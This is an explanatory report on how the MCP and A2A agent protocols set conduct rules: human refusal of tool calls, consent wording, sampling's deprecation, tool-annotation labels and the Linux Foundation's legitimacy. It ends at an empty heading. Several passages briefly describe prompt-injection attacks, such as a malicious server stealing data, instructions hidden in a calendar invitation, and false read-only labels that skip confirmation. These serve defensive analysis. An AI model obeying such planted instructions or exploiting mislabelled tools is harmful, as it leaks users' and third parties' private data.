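# Who sets the rules of conduct in AI agent protocols: MCP, A2A and the Linux Foundation

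## What agent protocols are and how they come to govern behaviour

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as calling software or delegating work. To do this, it has to exchange messages with other programs. An agent protocol is a shared specification of the format of those messages and how each side should respond to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets separate agents find each other, delegate tasks and return results.

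Most of the text of the MCP and A2A protocols concerns data formats, but some of it concerns behaviour, including when a person should be able to refuse an agent's action, what an agent may keep hidden, and who is responsible for safety. Both protocols are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. The AAIF's members are mainly technology companies, but the protocols' rules affect many people who have never heard of either protocol. This raises the question of whether such a body has the authority to make those rules.

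### One request through both protocols

Suppose a person in Mountain View, California, asks an assistant what the weather is like for a drive to San Francisco airport and which route avoids tolls.

In MCP, the assistant application is called the host. The program that offers a tool, here a weather service, is the server, and the part of the host that maintains the connection to that server is the client. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor creates a separate client for each server it connects to.

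Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the current specification on this exchange, also uses a weather tool as its example. The client first sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a list of its tools, each with a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool needs, in this case only a location. The language model inside the host then picks a tool based on the descriptions and the person's question. The client sends a second request, `tools/call`, with the tool's name and the argument "Mountain View". The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text, which the client passes to the model. If a call fails, for instance because the model requested a date in the past, the server can return an explanation and the model can correct the date and try again.

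Looking up the weather is harmless, but the same two messages are also used for tools that send an email, delete a file or move money.

To get the route, the assistant contacts another company's agent over A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a similar job. The assistant fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed web path that lists the agent's identity, abilities, address and authentication requirements. It then sends a message, such as "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" in Ghumare's sample code. The remote agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state goes from submitted to working, may pause while the agent waits for more input or authentication, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The remote agent returns the finished route as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. If the job is long, the assistant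 can check on it at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the remote agent an address to notify.

The remote agent may well use MCP itself to query a map. The assistant cannot tell, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The assistant can see a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the tools, memory or planning behind them. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that an agent uses MCP to call a capability and A2A to ask another agent to do work. By this point, one question about a drive has passed through the software of two or three companies, and what each company owes the person who asked depends partly on the text of the protocols.

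### Rules about formats and rules about people

Specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding each provision is. The Model Context Protocol specification takes the meanings of these words from RFC 2119, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD is weaker. Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* defines it to mean that there may be valid reasons to ignore the provision in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the implications first. MAY marks a provision as optional.

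The chapter on tools uses the word SHOULD for two very different provisions. One is that a tool's name should be no longer than 128 characters and contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. The other is that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call.

The naming provision is a formatting rule. If a developer puts a comma in a tool's name, some clients may mishandle it, and the developer will probably find out. The provision on refusal is a conduct rule, meaning a provision about how an agent, or the software around it, should behave towards people or other agents. Breaking it does not disrupt the exchange of messages. A host that never consults the person can send exactly the same `tools/call` message as a host that always does, because the standard fields hold the tool's name, its arguments and some technical data about the client, but no record of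 consent. The server therefore cannot tell whether the person was consulted, and the person may find out only after the email has been sent.

Some provisions fall between the two kinds. MCP allows a server's developer to have certain inputs copied into the header of a web request, where network equipment can read them. Most of the rules for this are about permitted characters and data types, and a client that connects over the web MUST discard any tool that breaks them. Developers also SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data for copying, since intermediaries can see the headers, but this is only a recommendation. The strength of the wording here depends more on what a program can check than on the potential harm to a person.

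### Why developers follow a text that binds nobody

No authority obliges a company to use MCP or A2A. They are de facto standards, specifications that become the norm because most people adopt them. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects. A network effect exists when something becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

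Developers adopt a common format largely because it reduces the number of connections they have to build. If every application connects to every tool differently, *N* applications and *M* tools need up to *N* × *M* adapters. With a common format, each application and each tool implements the format once, for a total of *N* + *M* implementations. For 20 applications and 500 tools, that is 520 implementations instead of up to 10,000 adapters. The developer of the 501st tool can then reach all 20 applications by using the common format, while a developer who invents a better format can't reach any of them until somebody else adopts it.

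Official backing does not easily overcome this. In the 1980s the main competitor to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that today's internet runs on, was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a model that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing with the international body for telephone and telegraph standards. The European Community, IBM and national telephone administrations endorsed OSI, but TCP/IP had the users. By the early 1990s, Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email that ran over TCP/IP. The AI companies have so far yielded to the same pressure more quickly. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began to support MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. IBM released its own Agent Communication Protocol that same month and merged it into A2A in August.

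Many developers also follow the text without reading much of it, because they build on a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code that implements the protocol. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 81.1% used an official SDK to communicate with servers. A library can also enforce rules. According to Ghumare, A2A version 0.3 tolerated an agent that sent a free-standing message after it had opened a task, but under version 1.0 the server code returns an error.

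These mechanisms get developers to follow formatting rules much more reliably than conduct rules. A library can check the order of messages, but an application's designer decides whether it stops to ask a person and whether that person can understand the question. Asking permission also doesn't bring a host more tools, so the network effect gives its maker no reason to do it. Majeed and colleagues describe developers who integrate MCP servers as having no conventions for human oversight, even though the specification includes recommendations on it. The conduct rules still have some influence, because product teams find them when they look up what a host ought to do, and a customer or a regulator could hold a company to them. This influence is weaker than that of an error message and depends on people caring about what is in the text.

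Third parties are free to deviate from either protocol, but Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever can define the specification "exercises significant power over the ecosystem without any formalised authority".

### From company projects to one foundation

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates MCP to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers and the two began to build it. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024. Google followed with A2A in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, which announced the transfer on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation was formed on 9 December 2025 with MCP, contributed by Anthropic, and contributions from OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Companies in its highest fee tier have their own seats on its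 board. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and on 17 August moved from the Linux Foundation's wider portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted both protocols since then (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

How widely used the protocols appear to be depends on what one counts, and downloads give the largest number. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of five official MCP SDKs in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against more than 90 million in November 2025. These figures don't count users, because automated systems download the same library every time they rebuild a program, but such repeat downloads alone can't easily explain an almost eightfold rise in a year.

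Counts of servers are much lower. The AAIF cited more than 10,000 published MCP servers at its launch in December 2025. Stein searched GitHub and public lists for *How are AI agents used?* (2026) and, according to Bucknall and colleagues, found over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues add that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts, though publishing a small program costs far less than putting a computer online did in the 1970s. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a page on the market-tracking site AgentMarketIndex, had 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all from MCP's official registry. Only 24,806 named a software package whose installations could be measured, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installations. Most published servers may therefore have few users or none.

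One server can offer many tools. Stein's dataset held 177,436 of them. In October 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* drew on 17 online marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code. That is more than seven times Stein's figure, but the collection methods differ too much to infer a growth rate from the two figures.

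The number of actual tool calls would be the best measure of how often MCP's conduct rules come into play, but there is little public evidence of it. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls in August 2026 as in January, but doesn't give the absolute number. For A2A, the published figures mostly describe its supporters. The AAIF counted more than 150 organisations behind the protocol in August 2026, and its undated *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations. There are also signs of large-scale use. The phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its built-in assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way, so that people can send messages and place calls through them.

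### Power and legitimacy

Adoption on this scale is evidence of power, the ability to get others to follow a rule. Legitimacy is the right to make rules for others, and a body can have either without the other. For example, the maker of a popular navigation app can send thousands of cars a day through a village, and the village council may be unable to stop them even though it has the right to regulate that traffic. Sociologists also use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a ruler has such a right, but that belief can be mistaken even when it is widespread.

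A standard-setter's right to make rules could rest on input or output, two grounds that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished when writing about the European Union. Vivien Schmidt later added a third, throughput, between them.

Input legitimacy rests on who has a say. An elected council can claim it because residents chose the people who made its parking rules. MCP has a partial equivalent. Since July 2025 it has had a formal procedure through which anyone can propose a change. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 2,500 contributors to the project and describe them as developers. People whose mail an agent reads have had little part in the project. The AAIF's case for A2A's move rests on neutrality, meaning that no single company controls a protocol on which direct competitors depend. That protects the companies from each other but doesn't give anyone outside them a say.

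Throughput legitimacy depends on how fairly and openly a body reaches its decisions, regardless of who takes part. The IETF's traditional motto, "rough consensus and running code", describes a procedure of this kind. Proposals come with working implementations, and a specification changes as people test it. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether the IETF's formal openness makes it open in practice. Their worry about the agent protocols is the more basic one that a small number of individuals and companies hold the power to decide.

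A rule has output legitimacy when its results serve the people it affects. MCP's common message format has a good claim to this, because it saves developers from writing thousands of adapters and does no obvious harm to anyone else. A rule on how to spell a tool's name may need no other justification. A rule on refusal is harder to defend this way because the people affected want different things from it. A developer who runs an agent overnight does not want it to stop and ask, but someone whose savings the agent can reach may want it to ask every time. Somebody has to decide how much each preference counts before anyone can call the result good.

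## MCP's rule that a person should be able to refuse a tool call

MCP's main protection against an unwanted action is a recommendation. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 recommends, using the word SHOULD, "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". To make this possible, an application SHOULD show which tools the model can reach, give a clear visual sign when the model uses one, and ask the person to confirm operations. The security considerations at the end of the chapter add that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations" and SHOULD show the person the inputs to a call before sending it, so that private data is not sent out unnoticed.

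The three provisions differ in strictness. Suppose an assistant is about to email a hotel. The mildest provision is met if the person can watch the assistant work and press a stop button, although they can deny the call only if they are quick enough. Under the recommendation to confirm operations, the person should be asked before the email is sent. Under the recommendation at the end of the chapter, the person should be asked only if emailing a hotel is a sensitive operation, a term the chapter does not define. A developer who wants to interrupt people as little as possible can follow the mildest provision.

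### What the wording obliges a developer to do

Under the IETF's definition of SHOULD, a developer may depart from the rule for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. MCP does not list valid reasons or ask developers to record theirs, and nobody checks them. A company could reasonably claim a valid reason if it runs an agent overnight, when nobody is awake to refuse a tool call. It would have a weaker case if its reason was that confirmation prompts are bad for sales.

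Just before the rule, the same chapter lets applications present tools however they like, because the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". This is compatible with the rule, which recommends that the person be able to refuse but lets the application choose how, for example through a dialog box, a spoken question or a message to the person's phone. But the chapter also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. An application that calls every tool without asking is therefore using MCP as designed, even though it ignores a recommendation.

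The front page of the specification has stronger language. The June 2026 draft states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must consent to and understand all data access and operations. However, this "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such words their technical force "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The lower-case word has its ordinary English meaning, and the specification attaches no defined consequence to it. The same page acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level, and then uses capitals for a weaker provision, that implementors SHOULD build robust consent flows into their applications.

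In an essay on confirmation fatigue, Changkun Ou quotes the sentence about hosts with a capitalised MUST, then criticises the specification for undermining its own mandate. The specification's "must" is lowercase, so the sentence was not a mandate in that technical sense. The mistake is understandable given the wording, and a customer who reads the front page may also expect more than the definitions require developers to deliver.

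The front page's standard would also be hard to meet in full, because a program can record that someone clicked a button but not that they understood what would happen next. The text also doesn't specify how long consent lasts. If a person chooses "always allow" for an email tool in March, the host has in one sense obtained explicit consent before every later call, even though it never asked about the email the agent sends to a stranger in June.

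### The wording since 2024

The first version of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated 5 November 2024, already contains the rule's main sentence and the three recommendations under it. MCP was then still an Anthropic project and had no formal procedure for proposing changes.

Later versions repeat the passage word for word, including those of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, and MCP's working draft still had it in early December 2026. The developer Simon Willison quoted the passage in April 2025, two weeks after the second version came out.

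Much of the text around the refusal rule has changed. The chapter now has a warning that clients MUST distrust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. The July 2026 revision, the largest since MCP's launch, rebuilt the way clients and servers connect. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists nine major and twelve minor changes in that revision, none of them to the refusal rule.

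There has been little public argument about whether the rule is strong enough. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, described several ways a malicious server could steal data, then advised developers to treat the SHOULDs in this passage as MUSTs. No SEP (a written proposal to change MCP) appears to have taken up the suggestion. The closest thing to a formal discussion is in Model Context Protocol's April 2026 *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets out the work of a group on labels for tools. It lists as an open question how such labels should interact with requirements for human involvement.

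The people who run MCP today inherited this rule more than they decided on it. They could have changed it in any of the four later versions, so keeping it was a choice of a kind. But there is no public record of them comparing the interests of people who want to be asked before a tool call with those of people who do not.

### Stricter rules for forms and installation

MCP's maintainers have strengthened similar rules, including one on elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information, such as a username, in the middle of a task. When the feature first appeared, in the June 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), applications SHOULD offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Five months later, the revised Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) made this a MUST for clients. It also required them to let people review and change their answers to a form before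 sending it. A server MUST NOT use a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials. It has to direct the person to a web page instead, so that the secret never passes through the client.

Under the July 2026 revision, a server can ask the user a question only while it is working on a request from that user's client, according to the revision's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Earlier versions only recommended this limit. The announcement gives the example of a server that asks "Delete 3 files?" before going ahead. A server's developer can therefore give the user a chance to refuse even if the host does not.

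Unlike consent to a tool call, the answer to such a question is part of the message exchange. The client returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel", and the server can act on it. But the server cannot tell who chose the answer, so a MUST has the same enforcement problem here as a SHOULD. According to the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python SDK, a client that is itself an agent might generate a response automatically instead of asking the user.

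The other stricter rule covers installation. Many MCP servers are programs that run on the user's own computer, and some applications let people install one by clicking a link. Without a safeguard, that click can run any command an attacker has put in the link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that a client MUST first display the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the person to approve it. If the person refuses, the client MUST NOT go ahead. The proposal is now final.

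This requirement doesn't change the protocol's messages, so a server can't enforce it any more than it can enforce the rule on tool calls. The front page's point about enforcement therefore cannot fully explain why the rule on tool calls is only a SHOULD. A more plausible reason is that people install a server once, usually while sitting at the computer, whereas an agent may call tools hundreds of times in an afternoon, sometimes with nobody there. Delimarsky accepts that a consent dialog adds friction even to installation, and that some people will approve a malicious command despite the warning.

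### How the approval rule weighed on sampling

Friction contributed to the decline of a third feature, called sampling. A server that needs a language model, for example to summarise a document, can use sampling to ask the host to run the host's model. The server's developer then needs no account with a model provider. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) has the same kind of rule as the chapter on tools, that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny the request. Applications SHOULD also let that person see and edit the prompt, and review the model's response before the server receives it.

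Following all of this means asking the person for approval many times. In the chapter's worked example, a server needs the weather in Paris and London, and the person approves four things: the server's request to the model, the model's proposed calls to a weather tool, the request that sends the results back to the model, and the final answer.

MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026. It stays in the specification for at least twelve months, but new products SHOULD NOT adopt it. The proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, cites low adoption among client developers, which it attributes partly to the complexity of implementing sampling correctly. Human approval comes first in its list of what a correct implementation "requires", although the specification only recommends approval. At least some of the people closest to MCP seem to have regarded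 approval as part of implementing sampling correctly.

Servers that need a model are now supposed to contact a model provider directly. The proposal presents this as a security gain, because a malicious server can no longer use sampling to feed instructions to the user's model or extract data through it. It does not discuss the drawback that no protocol rule requires a server calling its own model to show anyone the prompt. The November 2025 front page, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), included a principle that users must explicitly approve sampling requests and should control the prompt. The June 2026 draft no longer includes that principle.

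### What applications ask and how often people agree

Applications that programmers use on their own computers generally ask for approval by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires manual approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. It also has an option, whose name begins with "dangerously", that turns off all permission checks. Visual Studio Code asks before it runs an MCP tool, but the user can approve that tool for the session, for the project or permanently.

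In agents that companies build for others, the developer often decides which tool calls need the user's approval. In Agno's *Confirmation Required MCP Toolkit*, sample code for a library for building agents, the developer lists the tools that the user must confirm. MCP's maintainers do not expect hosts to ask about every call either. In a blog post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a host might automatically approve a tool labelled read-only if it comes from a trusted server, and ask about one labelled destructive.

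The best public data on how people use these settings come from Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on a February 2026 Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but cautions that some of it may come from people changing a cautious default to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike the product may also leave before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users more trusting than a typical newcomer would become. The data also come mostly from programmers using one product, which edits files and runs commands as well as calling MCP tools.

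Automatic approval can be consistent with the refusal rule. The same study found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Users who switch off the prompts can still stop the agent, but only while they are watching the screen, and perhaps not before a fast and irreversible action. Figures on settings do not show whether users are watching.

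People who keep the prompts usually approve the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that nearly all of the requests were harmless and users judged them correctly, or that users had stopped reading them. After many harmless requests, a person starts to approve by habit and is likely to approve a harmful one too, which is known as approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue. To measure it, a researcher would have to mix known harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users caught.

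Ou cites evidence from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on a company's computers. More than 90% of the centres reported being overwhelmed by backlogs. Software that ranked the alerts by priority suppressed 54% of false alarms and cut response times by 22.9%, with a detection accuracy of 95.1%. Ou concludes that filtering by risk works better than asking a person to approve everything. The comparison probably understates the problem for personal assistants, since analysts are paid to study alerts, while most people just want a task done, such as booking a hotel. However, a filter depends on accurate information about which calls are risky, and a host often has to get that information from the server whose tool it is about to call.

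If Ou is right, the strictest reading of MCP's rule, which requires asking before every operation, could protect people less than a narrower reading that requires asking only about risky calls. A person who sees two questions a day may read both. This supports a better rule about when to ask, but it does little to address applications that never ask, or users who had no say in which calls count as risky.

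### AGENTS.md and whose instructions prevail

The AAIF also oversees AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed when the foundation was formed. AGENTS.md is a convention for a plain text file, kept alongside a software project's code, that tells coding agents how to work on the project, for example which tests to run before finishing. A large project can have several such files in different folders. If their instructions conflict, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, but an explicit instruction from the user in the chat overrides all of them.

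Like MCP's refusal rule, the AGENTS.md rule puts the person using the agent first, but this can override the wishes of the people who wrote the file. Suppose a company's file tells agents never to change the payment code without a second programmer's review, and an employee in a hurry tells the agent to skip the review. Under the rule, the agent should follow the employee's instruction. The employer might well have preferred the opposite, and would need another safeguard, such as a code-hosting service that blocks unreviewed changes. The rule also doesn't help users who don't know what is in the file, because the file still applies to any subject they haven't mentioned.

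The convention has no capitalised key words and no message format that a program could check. It works only as far as developers tell their models about the order of precedence and the models follow it. Developers have a reason to do this, because a coding agent that ignores direct instructions irritates its users. They don't have that reason to follow MCP's rule, since asking for permission can make a product more irritating.

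### Whether a SHOULD changes behaviour

Several widely used applications ask by default before they act, but this is weak evidence that MCP's recommendation caused them to. The default matters because most people never change most settings, but the companies had their own reasons to ask. Visual Studio Code and the code editor Cursor both had consent dialogs for installation before MCP required them, as Delimarsky notes. Claude Code also asks before actions that have nothing to do with MCP.

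Writing the practice down can still help companies that come later. Delimarsky argued that without the installation rule, developers might unknowingly create unsafe designs. A recommendation also gives critics like Willison a published standard to judge applications by.

Business customers can apply more pressure than critics. In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, a post on the AAIF's site, Caldeira (2026) describes human approval of destructive changes as "not optional in regulated environments". A bank that needs such approval can refuse to buy an agent without it. But this obligation comes from the bank's regulator and its own policies, and would exist even if MCP had never mentioned refusal.

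Law and contracts could give the wording more force. A buyer's contract could oblige the supplier to treat the SHOULDs in the chapter on tools as requirements. If an agent emptied someone's account, a court hearing the claim could ask why the company ignored a published recommendation and whether it had weighed the consequences, as the definition of SHOULD requires. But the company could argue in its defence that the industry's own specification left the matter to the company's judgment. Dividing responsibility between MCP's authors and the companies that build on it already led to a dispute in 2026 over unsafe configurations.

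However, developers face almost no consequences for ignoring the rule, and doing so may well make an application seem faster and more pleasant to use. As noted earlier, Majeed and colleagues found that developers who integrate MCP servers lack conventions for human oversight, which is what one would expect if the recommendation had little effect outside the best-known products. The large share of automatically approved sessions in Claude Code is weaker evidence, because users chose automatic approval themselves, and a rule meant to give people control can hardly forbid that choice.

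The only documented effect of expecting human approval is in sampling, where it helped to discourage developers from supporting the feature. But a protocol can also make it easier to stop and ask. Before July 2026, a server that needed an answer from a person had to keep a connection open while it waited. Now it can return its question, end the exchange and continue when the client resends the request with the answer, even if the person takes an hour to reply. Caldeira shows how a company can use this to pause an agent for approval without tying up its systems. The new format will not change what developers do if they never intended to ask, but it removes an engineering obstacle that the recommendation had left in place for those who were put off by it.

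## MCP's labels for risky tools

A host that asks the user only about risky calls must be able to recognise them. MCP lets a server's developer attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool, which the specification calls annotations. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), a survey by a developer of MCP security software, credits Basil Hosmer of Anthropic with writing the change that added them to the specification in March 2025. The labels have become more relevant since then. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's finding that tools which directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

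### The four labels and their defaults

The labels' names end in "Hint" because they don't guarantee how a tool behaves. The meanings and defaults below come from MCP's published schema, and the last column is based on examples in a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
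| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things; if false, it only adds them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does and a memory tool does not | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

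The second and third labels matter only for tools that are not read-only.

Suppose an address-book server offers two tools, `list_contacts` and `delete_contact`, and its developer has labelled neither. A client that follows the defaults must treat both as able to modify data, destroy it, have a further effect if called twice and reach outside parties. Since the defaults are the same for both tools, the client either requires approval before showing users their own contacts or allows deletions without approval.

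Now the developer adds labels. `list_contacts` gets `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. `delete_contact` gets `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: true`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. Deletion is idempotent here because deleting contact 42 a second time changes nothing. A tool that deleted whichever contact came first in the list would not be idempotent. If the client's policy is to run read-only tools from trusted servers automatically and get the user's approval for everything else, the client now lists contacts without approval but needs it to delete one. If the connection drops during an approved deletion, the client can safely send the request again.

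Only the read-only label on `list_contacts` changed whether the client asks the user, because the destructive label on `delete_contact` restates the default. Every default is the worst case, so any label that differs from its default makes the tool look safer. If a developer forgets the labels, users get some unnecessary questions, but a dishonest developer can use false labels to avoid questions altogether.

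### Why clients must distrust the labels

Clients MUST distrust labels from untrusted servers because a malicious developer can label a `delete_contact` tool read-only, and the protocol does not check the label against the code.

MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised this problem when the labels were first under review. He wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The maintainers compromised: clients treat labels as untrusted by default, but each client determines how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server.

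A company that runs its own address-book server behind a login has good reason to believe that server's labels, while someone who installed a server found online has much less. But most clients don't distinguish between the two and, according to the March 2026 post, treat any server the user has installed as trusted. In those clients, the MUST therefore excludes almost nothing.

The labels are therefore most useful when the server is honest but the model makes a mistake. If a user asks an agent to tidy up an address book and the model decides to delete forty people, an accurate label can trigger a confirmation dialog first. A company can also combine labels with other information, for example by blocking open-world tools once an agent has read private data. For a guarantee that data cannot leave, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

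### What the vocabulary leaves out

The labels show whether a tool is destructive and whether it has contact with the outside world. They do not show whether it reads private data, sends data out or spends money, whether its effects can be undone, or whether it affects anyone besides the user.

These omissions matter even when every label is accurate. `list_contacts` is read-only, so a client may run it without asking, even if the address book contains a friend's unlisted number. A later tool call can then send that number to a stranger. A tool that places a €2,000 order adds a record and deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. A tool that moves a contact to a recoverable bin may have the same label as one that permanently erases the contact.

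The best-known argument for further labels is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data through an agent with all three, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in, say, a calendar invitation. The present labels don't identify private data. Dumbris adds that `openWorldHint` covers both reading untrusted content and sending data out, without distinguishing between them.

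Companies have filled some of these gaps with their own definitions. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to set `destructiveHint` when a tool can have irreversible or hard-to-reverse outcomes. OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT apps requires that a read-only tool also send no data outside ChatGPT. MCP's definitions include neither condition.

Developers interpret `openWorldHint` in at least three ways. OpenAI's guide allows developers to set it to false for a tool limited to a private account, even if another company hosts that account. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for a sales platform, sets it to true for every Outreach tool because they all reach the company's own backend. At GitHub, a developer proposed adding it to tools that return text written by users, so that clients could warn that the text might be untrusted (omgitsads, in *Add open world hints for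 tools*). A tool for an online address book limited to one user's account could therefore be labeled false under OpenAI's interpretation but true under Outreach's. A client that receives the label can't tell which interpretation the developer intended.

### Proposals for new labels

The idea of a label for sensitive tools predates the four current labels. In February 2025 a developer proposed a flag for operations that need heightened security (bilby91 (2025), in *Add sensitive flag for the Tool*), and a commenter pointed to similar discussions already under way. By March 2026, five SEPs for new labels or closely related features were open. A SEP is a "proposal" until a maintainer agrees to sponsor it, when it becomes a "draft".

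Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, a proposal on trust and sensitivity, after their companies ran into gaps in the labels while using MCP in their products. It would label the results of tool calls as well as the tools. In the address-book example, the server could mark the returned contacts as private. The client would then treat the whole session as sensitive, and could later raise the session's sensitivity level but not lower it. If the model then tried to send an email, the client could ask the user first, even if it might have allowed the same email in a fresh session. The proposal also has fields for signs of malicious activity and where data came from.

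Kapil Sharma of Microsoft wrote a trial version in Python, with a fictional health clinic as one of its examples (kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*). The trial version adds labels for where data goes and how severe an outcome could be. Its categories of sensitive data include credentials, financial data and data under HIPAA, the US law on health records. Including HIPAA would put one country's legal category into a protocol that developers use worldwide.

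SEP-1984, by GitHub user sambhav, proposes a comprehensive set of labels for governance and user interfaces. Maintainer Jonathan Hefner commented on an early draft that it was "not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently" after receiving the labels.

Morrow also wrote *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), which would make the existing labels more precise. A tool that can both read and delete files has to carry the destructive label even when an agent is only using it to read. Under the proposal, a client could send the server the intended inputs before the call and get back labels for that operation. One reviewer suggested combining all such advance checks in one exchange, and Morrow rewrote the proposal to do this. Another asked what a client should do if the reply also changed the inputs the tool accepts. The proposal went more than two months without a sponsor. When a maintainer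 asked about this, Morrow replied that several people were interested, including some at major companies, but that he wasn't sure how to find a sponsor. One came forward at the end of January 2026, and the proposal became a draft on 4 February.

Dumbris describes a separate discussion of proposed labels for sensitive data, for sending data out (`egressHint`) and for reversible effects. A client could not tell from any of these labels that a tool spends money. SEP-1862 mentions cost estimates as a possible later use but leaves them out of its scope.

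The March 2026 post also set out five questions for judging new labels. What would a client do differently because of the label? Is the label useful if the server is untrusted? Could developers instead use the `_meta` field, which already accepts custom data? Does the label help a client reason about combinations of tools? Does the label's value depend on its being true? If so, the rule belongs in a mechanism that can enforce it.

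The first question is a sensible way to keep useless fields out of a protocol, but it favours the user over third parties. Before sending a friend's phone number to a stranger, a client can check with its user but not with the friend. A label for effects on third parties could still trigger a warning to the user, though its supporters would have to show that clients would display the warning.

An MCP interest group on tool annotations now reviews the proposals together. Its April 2026 charter names eight members, five from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and one each from OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Morrow and Reichel, who lead the group, also wrote SEP-1913, and Dumbris lists Morrow as a co-author of the post with the five questions. The people choosing which risks deserve a label therefore come from companies that build or use the tools. However, the group can only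 make recommendations, and in a volunteer project the people who care most about a subject often do most of the work.

In July 2026 the charter listed SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417 (on model preferences), all as drafts. Three narrower ideas on the March list, `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`, had no sponsor at the time and do not appear in the charter. In late November the charter still described the proposals as under discussion and named the original four labels as the current set. It also left open whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

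### How applications use the labels

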